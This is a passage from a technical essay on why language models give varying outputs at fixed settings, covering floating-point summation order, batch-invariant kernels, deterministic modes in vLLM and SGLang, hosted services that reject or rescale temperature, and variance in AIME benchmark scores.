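In principle, an outsider could have compared Haiku 3.5 on Anthropic's own service with the same model on Bedrock or Vertex AI, where the fault didn't occur. With an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator would need about 40,000 answers from each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 80% to 79.2%. A task in which almost every token is certain, such as copying out a passage, would probably have been more sensitive, because a missing top token would cause a visible mistake.

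Neither test could have identified the cause, because an outsider would have needed the logits and the list of candidate tokens for a request that went wrong, along with details of the batch and the compiled code. The request's settings would not have helped, because they were correct. Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to its infrastructure, so Claude's tokens could come from the wrong distribution even when the settings were correct and the weights were unchanged.

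Complaints about quality are also weak evidence of a sampler fault in particular. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes later complaints about the coding tool Claude Code. Users again reported widely varying symptoms, but Anthropic traced them to three product changes that did not affect the API or the model weights.

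## Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Even without a sampler fault like Claude's, a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can still vary between runs.

### Ten runs with the same settings

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks. They used hosted versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B, with temperature at 0, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart.

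The text varied more between runs than the answers did. On a task about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions but wrote identical text on only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same option in all ten runs on half the questions and wrote identical text on none. Longer outputs were less stable.

The paper also reports gaps of about 70 points between a score that counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right and a score that requires all ten to be right. These gaps are easy to misread because every actual run scored somewhere between the two.

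Atil and colleagues couldn't see inside the hosted services, so they could only guess at the cause. They suspected speed optimizations such as batching, partly because Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without such optimizations. Later work has largely confirmed their suspicion.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers usually store non-integers as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the same numbers can give different totals in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

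(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 1e20, so rounding erases it. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

In bf16, the order of addition can change the result even when the numbers are closer in size. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is too small on its own to change the rounded total. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

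A model's logits come from long chains of such sums, many with thousands of terms, so a change in order can shift them slightly.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

A small shift in token probabilities changes the output only if the top tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show such a case in two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

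Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. They recorded the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in three models' output. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, but at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. In bf16, moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063.

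They estimate the chance of a flip at any one token as

p = ½ × P(gap < shift)

where the half is there because only a shift in one direction helps the second token. The chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is then 1 − (1 − p)^L. For small shifts, the probability in the formula is roughly proportional to the shift, with a factor between 0.06 and 0.17. Taking 0.1 as the factor and 0.063 as the shift, p is about 0.3%, and a 500-token answer has a 79% chance of changing. In fp32 the typical shift is about 0.00002, which brings that chance down to about 0.05%. The formula's predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates that Cooper and colleagues observed.

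Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on requests one at a time and then again under a shared load. The two outputs for each request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the second difference.

### A thousand identical requests

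Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At that point, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the kernels that ran the model with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

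Servers batch requests because this is much faster than handling them one at a time. Batch size affects how the kernels divide up their sums. With many requests, each GPU core can do whole sums on its own, but with only a few, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the rounding, so the same request can get slightly different logits at a quiet time and a busy one, even though no text passes between users' requests.

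Many people instead attributed the different answers to GPUs running calculations in parallel. If a kernel adds each partial result as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed this, "like many others", and Yuan and colleagues also described the order as depending on thread scheduling.

Thinking Machines Lab objected that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The kernels that normally compute a model's logits don't add results in order of arrival. They produce the same logits for the same batch, but the batch depends on other users' requests, which a user can't control. In the Feynman test, making the kernels independent of batch size removed all the variation, which supports this account.

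The older explanation still applies to some code. For example, vLLM has a kernel for LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customize a model) that adds numbers in the order they arrive, except in deterministic mode, which fixes the order. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues hold under either explanation, because changing the GPU or the batch size can change the order of addition even without randomness.

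### The fix for each operation, and its cost

Three operations in a typical model involve long sums. Thinking Machines Lab made each of them batch-invariant, which means that a token gets the same result in a batch of any size:

- **Normalization** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest fix is never to split this sum between cores, even if some are idle.
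- **Matrix multiplication** normally uses different kernels for different batch sizes. The fix is to use one kernel configuration for all of them, which costs about 20% of the speed.
- **Attention** combines information from earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, but use a different number of blocks when the server is busier. The fix sets the block size instead, for example three blocks of 256 and one of 232. The kernel also has to lay out stored and new tokens in the same way, however much of the text the server has already processed.

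On a test with 1,000 short outputs from Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published later that month, reported that SGLang's deterministic version took 34% longer than normal on average with its two main attention kernels.

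Making one request deterministic can also slow down other users' requests. Gond and colleagues added an eleventh request to a batch of ten in SGLang. The server produced 931 tokens a second when no request needed determinism, but only about 415 when the new one did, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. They propose generating text at normal speed, rechecking it in batches of a fixed size, and redoing it from the first token that doesn't match. More than half of their requests needed nothing redone. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding and scheduling so that standard kernels can give repeatable results.

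### Precision, GPUs and batch size

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in vLLM under 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of the 12 accuracy scores, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but fp16 has three more bits of precision.

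| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, fp16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract understates the largest spread, because the 9% is a standard deviation. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. On AIME'24, which has 30 problems, that is a difference of at least six problems. The same model's standard deviation on MATH500 was only about 1 point, so the small size of AIME'24 is part of the reason for the large spread.

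The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their long outputs contain more places where a near-tie can occur. On AIME'24 in bf16, the length of their answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH500 in bf16, 99.6% of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's answers differed between at least two configurations, with the first difference after 65 tokens on average. In fp32, 5.8% differed, with the first difference after about 1,800 tokens on average.

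fp32 takes twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores most weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32, using 34% less memory than full fp32. For a single greedy run they recommend fp32. Otherwise, they advise sampling several answers at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. Averaging does help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of precision. With 64 sampled answers per AIME'24 problem, the average scores of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model varied more between configurations in fp32 (0.74 points) than in bf16 (0.37), which Yuan and colleagues put down to the small number of problems.

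Higher precision makes differences in output rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU and found that, in bf16, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different text on at least two of them, depending on the model and test. LayerCast, which computes at higher precision, reduced this to at most 0.51%. They then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU, and only one problem on one test still differed. They traced that difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

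They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. Llama 3.2's prompt template normally includes the current date, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model different prompts. This alone produced apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

### How far benchmark scores move

On large tests with short answers, the effect on the score is usually small. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), greedy reruns of four open models on 6,596 reworded GSM8K questions changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the verdicts, about equally in both directions, so accuracy didn't shift systematically. In *MemCode* (2026), six temperature-zero runs of a system built on the hosted model GPT-4o-mini scored within 0.84 points of each other, or 13 questions out of 1,540. Scores varied most in the smallest category, which had 96 questions.

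The exact text is much less stable. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) asked three hosted models to write an exercise plan for each of six patients 20 times at temperature zero. Of the 120 plans from each model, GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. Before counting these, Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract the plan from each answer, which may have added or removed some differences.

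*M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, argues that temperature zero still greatly reduces variation, because only near-ties can change, whereas sampling can change any token the model is unsure of. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found less benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated answers at temperature zero matched no more often than those of nine models that don't let users control temperature. These were different models, so the comparison can't show what temperature zero did for Claude. The argument in *M-GATE* is convincing for short answers, but a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens will almost certainly reach a near-tie.

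### What a seed fixes

A seed fixes only the random draw, not the logits, the batch or the hardware, so changing it should make no difference at temperature zero. But Cooper and colleagues found that up to 25% of greedy outputs differed between runs with different seeds on the same GPU. They attribute this to changes in the batches, and the differences disappeared when they used their own kernels.

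Above temperature zero, fixing the seed makes the same text more likely but can't guarantee it. In the five-token example at T = 1, A has a probability of 0.6364. Suppose the sampler picks A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that value, and the seed produces 0.6363. If rounding lowers A's probability to 0.6362, the same random number selects B.

Batching can also change the random numbers used for sampling. SGLang avoids this by computing them from the seed with a fixed formula, adding them to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a seed sent with a request works even when deterministic mode is off, but the logits can still vary. When the mode is on, the default seed is 42, so an evaluator who wants ten different answers to one question has to send ten different seeds.

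Users of a hosted service normally can't control the batch or the hardware, so a fixed seed alone doesn't guarantee the same output. Atil and colleagues fixed the seed in all their runs and still saw the variation described above.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both frameworks now have a deterministic mode, and both leave it off by default. In SGLang, the operator turns it on by starting the server with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. When LMSYS introduced the option, it ran 50 trials of several prompts on Qwen3-8B in batches of varying size. Each test produced only one output in deterministic mode, compared with as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

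In vLLM, the operator turns on batch invariance by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as in beta and lists the models that vLLM's developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. The feature runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation on and on some AMD and Intel chips, whereas vLLM's earlier documentation listed an H100 or newer as a requirement.

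According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, a vLLM server gives reproducible results only in this mode. An offline program can instead turn off multiprocessing, which makes vLLM group the requests the same way each time. An earlier version of the page said that the server did not support reproducibility.

vLLM still guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. *Vosti* (2026) also points out that batch-invariant kernels can't help if the scheduler or the cache gives them different inputs. An evaluator who needs to reproduce exact text therefore has to record the temperature, the seed, the GPU model, the vLLM version and whether the deterministic mode was on.

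## Hosted models that reject, ignore or rescale temperature

Recording a run's temperature helps only if the service used that temperature. Several companies no longer let users choose the temperature of their newest models. A request for temperature zero may now return an error, or it may run at a different temperature without warning.

### The error from Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject a request as invalid, with a 400 error, if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but Anthropic warned that sending both would cause an error.

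Where a script fails depends on the library it uses. From version 1.0 on, Anthropic's Python library no longer defines the three settings, so a script that passes them fails before it sends a request. Most of Anthropic's libraries for other languages still define them, so the error appears only when the server rejects the request.

The error also exposed a setting that some users had not chosen, and that would probably have gone unnoticed if the model had ignored it. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the code editor Cursor selected the new model and got the message "temperature is deprecated for this model." Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor was still adding a temperature to requests sent through Bedrock, and later reported a fix. Anthropic's guide allows default values, so Cursor was probably sending a different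 one.

Anthropic's guide recommends steering the model with prompts instead, and notes that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. The experiments with repeated greedy runs support this, so users lose less than they might expect. Neither point explains why Anthropic removed the settings.

### The same request through OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single interface. It drops any temperature a user sets for Claude Opus 4.7, and the request succeeds. OpenRouter's and Anthropic's documents differ in the same way on Claude Sonnet 5, a later model. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives an example request with a temperature of 0.5, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, none of which has any effect, whereas Anthropic's *Migration guide* specifies a 400 error for non-default values.

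Dropping the settings is convenient for someone building a chatbot, because old code keeps working, but for an evaluator it is worse than an error, which would show that the settings hadn't been applied. Suppose someone tests Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, on 200 questions that the model has a 70% chance of getting right each time. All three runs actually use the same settings. Chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest scores about 5 points apart, which the tester could easily mistake for an effect of temperature. If the scores happened to agree, the tester might conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model.

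OpenRouter's treatment of a setting can also change over time. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored `reasoning.effort` on Claude 4.6 and newer models, and since then it has passed the value to Anthropic. A script that turned on reasoning and set effort to low would have started getting low effort that day, with no change to the script or the model. On older Claude models, OpenRouter replaces the two highest effort levels with "high", so comparing those two levels with "high" would test the same level three times.

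An evaluator can check whether a temperature setting works by sending an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random first name, 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest. If it does, the answers should vary much more in the second batch.

### Which models accept a temperature

Anthropic's newer guides keep the restriction. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit all three settings and warns that some values return an error. Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan tested 205 models for *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* and found 33 that offered no control over temperature, 27 of them from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. In *AIDABench*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed the settings they used for 11 models on data-analysis tasks.

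| Model and route | A requested temperature is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | accepted, but not together with top-p | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | rejected unless it is the default | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | rejected unless it is the default | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | to be removed from requests | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | to be left out; some values rejected | Anthropic, November 2026 |
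| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | ignored | OpenRouter, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family | rejected | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | ignored | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | ignored | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without thinking | accepted | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |

The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rows come from the evaluators' reports instead of the companies' own documentation, and newer models from these companies may behave differently.

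Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as ignoring the temperature setting, but according to Anthropic's guide, it returns an error. They cite "the provider's migration documentation" for models that silently ignore the setting, which sounds more like OpenRouter's guides than Anthropic's. If they accessed Opus 5 through an intermediary, both accounts could be right. An evaluation report therefore needs to name both the model and the service used to access it.

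### How DeepSeek converted a requested temperature

A service can also accept a temperature and change it. DeepSeek described such a conversion in its model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model from March 2025. Many users left the temperature in their API requests at the default of 1.0, but DeepSeek considered 0.3 the best value for this model. Its API therefore converted the requested temperature as follows:

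T_model = 0.3 × T_requested, if T_requested is between 0 and 1

T_model = T_requested − 0.7, if T_requested is above 1 and at most 2

The table applies this to the five-token example. The last two columns give the probability of A without and with the conversion.

| Requested | Model temperature | A, if used as requested | A, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.865 | 0.999 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.964 |
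| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.505 | 0.715 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.429 | 0.548 |

A user who requests 1.0 expects the model to write a token other than A more than a third of the time, but after the conversion the model does so less than 4% of the time. The conversion also distorts a temperature sweep. Below 1, each increase of 0.1 in the request raises the model's temperature by only 0.03, but above 1 the model's temperature rises by the full 0.1. If a model's accuracy fell steadily with its actual temperature, it would seem to fall more than three times as fast above 1 as below it.

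DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so two evaluators could both report "DeepSeek-V3-0324, temperature 1.0" but have sampled at different temperatures. One who ran the weights in vLLM would have sampled at 1.0, while one who used DeepSeek's API would have sampled at 0.3. The two would match if the vLLM user lowered the setting to 0.3 or the API user requested 1.7.

The model card covers only that version. Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking mode off and requested a temperature of 1.0. If DeepSeek still applied the conversion, the actual temperature was 0.3.

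### Repeating runs when temperature is out of reach

Dai and Fan measured how far a model can count. They showed it a row of identical letters, asked how many there were, and lengthened the row one letter at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. They requested temperature zero wherever they could, since each question has one right answer and sampling only adds noise. They kept the 33 models without temperature control because excluding them would have removed many of the strongest models. They marked each one in the data so that other researchers can exclude it. Another 25 models didn't accept a seed.

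A normal scan asks about each length only once. Without temperature control, a wrong answer could therefore mean that the model always fails at that length or that it was unlucky once. To see how much this mattered, Dai and Fan rescanned nine of these models five times each, around the length where counting broke down. Here are four of them:

| Model | Original result and 95% interval | Five rescans |
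|---|---|---|
| o3 | 103 (103 to 103) | 103, 103, 102, 102, 101 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 (95 to 96) | 106, 106, 96, 114, 108 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 (131 to 180) | 162, 162, 159, 179, 161 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 (208 to 208) | 210, 212, 210, 216, 209 |

The standard deviation of the rescans was between 0.7% and 6% of the model's capacity, which is small compared with the differences between models, whose capacities ranged over two orders of magnitude. Individual answers were much less stable, but a measure that combines many of them can still be steady. The five scans of GPT-5.2 were either all correct or all incorrect at only 39% of the lengths they shared, yet its measured capacity stayed between 152 and 159.

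The intervals in the middle column are often far too narrow because each reflects only how well a curve fits one scan and omits variation between scans. All five rescans of GPT-5.4 fell outside its interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard 95% interval calculated from the five rescans is about 98 to 114, which excludes the original result of 96.

Even the rescans may understate the variation because they covered only lengths close to the expected limit. When Dai and Fan started Gemini 3.7 Flash on much shorter rows, five scans gave results from 290 to 394, compared with 348 to 370 before. They conclude that one scan can differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30%, and they don't interpret differences of that size between two models.

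The counting test also showed that an intermediary can substitute a different model for the one requested. Dai and Fan scanned a reseller's service under eight Claude names, three GPT names and two Grok names. The Claude names all gave capacities of 460 to 480, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. They also gave identical answers at 197 or more of the 210 lengths tested. The GPT and Grok names all behaved like one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that the service used a single Claude model for all the Claude names and the small OpenAI model for the rest. An evaluator using this service would have published results for the wrong models even after recording every setting correctly.

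### Following each provider's recommendation

Yang and colleagues took a different approach from Dai and Fan in their benchmark of 603 tasks, such as answering questions about a spreadsheet or drawing a chart from it. A model can write and run code up to 20 times per task. For each model, they used the temperature its provider recommends and set top-p and top-k only if the recommendation included them. The temperatures were 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.6 or 0.7 for the Qwen models, and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, they left the settings blank and noted that the model ignores them. Readers can therefore tell that these settings had no effect and weren't left out by mistake.

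The two best models in the study had very different temperatures, but extra attempts helped them about equally:

| Model | Temperature | One attempt | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 59.43% | 70.78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 57.39% | 69.25% |

Claude's second and third attempts at temperature zero added 11.4 points, compared with 11.9 for Gemini. Claude's would have added almost nothing if temperature zero had made it repeat itself. On long tasks with many rounds of code, small early differences can grow, so an evaluator who loses access to temperature zero may not lose much stability. However, this compares only two different models, and a short multiple-choice test could give a different result.

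### Effort as the setting that remains

On Claude models without temperature control, users can still choose one of five effort levels, from low to max, which affect how many tokens the model uses on a request. Effort can change results too. In *3DCodeBench*, by Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), 12 models wrote scripts that build objects in the 3D-modeling program Blender. Raising the thinking budget from minimal to high increased the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's scripts that ran successfully by about 19 percentage points, but changed the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by fewer than five. Gao and colleagues explain that the smaller model used the extra tokens to work out which Blender commands were valid, which the larger models mostly got right without them.

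Hidden defaults are a problem for effort, as they are for temperature. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort if the request doesn't specify a level, and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high, so comparing them without setting the level gives one model an advantage. Naming the level doesn't fully solve this, because Anthropic changed each level's token use between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

The maximum output length also matters because thinking tokens count toward it. When a request doesn't mention thinking, Opus 4.8 runs without it but Opus 5 runs with it. A limit that was ample for Opus 4.8 could therefore cut off Opus 5 before it has written any of its answer.

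### Should providers fix the settings?

The clearest argument for taking the choice away from users is DeepSeek's reason for its conversion: most people never change the default, and a default that suits other models may be wrong for DeepSeek's. The provider also knows its model better than most users do, and a bad setting can make a model's output much worse, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in La Rosa's tests. Fixed settings also spare the provider complaints about poor answers caused by users' own settings.

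These are good reasons for a provider to choose the default carefully, but weaker reasons to reject every other value. vLLM also starts from the developer's settings, but each request can override them. A provider could do the same and warn users that other values may give worse answers.

Evaluators who can't set the temperature can't run greedy decoding, so they can't rerun an older temperature-zero test under the same conditions. They also can't vary the temperature to find the point at which a model's answers start to get worse. If two models' scores differ, part of the gap could come from the temperatures their providers chose, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

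An evaluator can still run each test several times, report the average with an interval based on the variation between runs, and record the date, the route and any setting that the service rejected or ignored. Saving a copy of the provider's documentation also helps, because companies replace it as models change. For example, a web address named for Claude 4.7 now leads to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

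## Competition mathematics scores at different temperatures

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier, but on a short test a lot of uncertainty remains however many runs the evaluator makes. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year, so each right answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. In 2025, many papers claimed improvements on AIME that amounted to one or two problems.

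### What repeated runs reduce

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Part of it is sampling error, because a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The rest comes from the choice of questions, because another 30 problems of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. Write x for the model's chance of getting a question right, n for the number of questions and K for the number of runs. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance of the average score is

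(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n

where E means the average over questions. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] 1/6. With 30 questions, the standard errors in points are:

| Runs averaged | From sampling | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
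| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Going from 10 runs to 64 barely reduces the total error. Even with unlimited runs, an evaluator would need more than 90 questions to bring it down to 3 points.

The split depends on the model. If it got every question either always right or always wrong, the whole 9.1 points would come from the choice of questions, and repeating the test wouldn't reduce the error. Temperature zero pushes a model toward that situation, so Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test with one-token answers, greedy decoding makes the model always right on questions where its chance of a correct answer was above one half, and always wrong where it was below. If those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, and on 30 questions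 the error that repetition can't remove would rise from 5.3 points to 9.1. The average can also change. If the chances were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score would rise from 67% to 75%. The rule is less exact for long mathematical answers, because greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which can fail on a problem the model usually solves.

The choice of questions matters less when two models answer the same problems, since a hard set lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that sampling noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for ranking two models than for measuring one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by about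 11 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator has only one overall score for each. If the evaluator pairs the answers and averages many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough.

### Fifty runs of AIME 2025

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, ran AIME 2025 50 times on each of several models, including two new ones from Microsoft. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

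| Model | Mean | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.5 | 5.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4 | 4.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0 | 4.6 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.5 | 4.9 |

Every run used the same questions, so the standard deviations don't include the error from the choice of questions. Even so, single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored from 30% to 70%, or 9 to 21 correct answers out of 30. Single runs of o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%.

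Phi-4-reasoning-plus has a mean score 4.5 points lower than o3-mini-high's, but if the scores are normally distributed, it would still win about a quarter of single-run comparisons. With 50 runs of each model, the gap is almost five times its standard error, so it is real for these 30 problems. The runs can't show whether it would hold on another 30.

Many evaluators at the time averaged five runs. Abdin and colleagues warn that two such averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, a gap of at least 5 points between two averages would occur by chance about one time in six, and a gap of at least 10 points less than one time in a hundred.

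The technical report is inconsistent about the temperature. The caption to the 50-run chart gives 0.8 for all models. The text gives 0.8 for the Phi models, 0.6 for the DeepSeek models and either 1.0 or the provider's default for the others. The text is probably right, since it cites DeepSeek's model cards for the 0.6 setting. If so, anyone relying on the caption would rerun most of the models at the wrong temperature.

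### Which claimed gains survived

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked many claims that extra training had improved small reasoning models. They listed the published AIME settings for 21 models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of runs per score ranged from 1 to 64.

They first measured how much the test conditions mattered, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tests were AIME'24, MATH500 and AMC'23, which has 40 problems from another competition. Their standard settings were a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and they varied one condition at a time:

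- **Seed.** Over 20 runs, scores on the two small tests varied by up to 15 points. The text calls this a standard deviation, but it is probably a range, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points.
- **Temperature.** Going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved a model's average by up to 15 points. The best averages came at higher temperatures, where single runs also varied more.
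- **Top-p.** Going from 0 to 1 moved the average by up to 8 points. Higher values generally did better and were no less stable.
- **Hardware.** On five computing clusters, AIME'24 averages differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.
- **Evaluation software.** Two packages that prepare prompts and grade answers gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but gave S1.1-7B 22.2% and 17.7%. The text describes such gaps as 1 to 2 points. With only three seeds, the 4.5-point gap could be chance.

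Some of this variation is noise that remains after averaging. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, a ten-run average has a standard error of 1.6 points. Averages for eleven temperatures with identical true scores would then span about 5 points, and averages for five identical clusters would span almost 4. The largest temperature effect is far larger than this, but chance could explain a good part of the hardware effect.

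Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model. This is safe only if the tuning uses questions that aren't on the test. Picking the highest-scoring of those eleven equally accurate temperatures on the test itself would inflate the score by about 2.5 points through chance.

They then retested the published models with tuned settings and ten seeds on each AIME. These are results for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and five models that other developers made from it by reinforcement learning, with the standard deviation across seeds:

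| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (original) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
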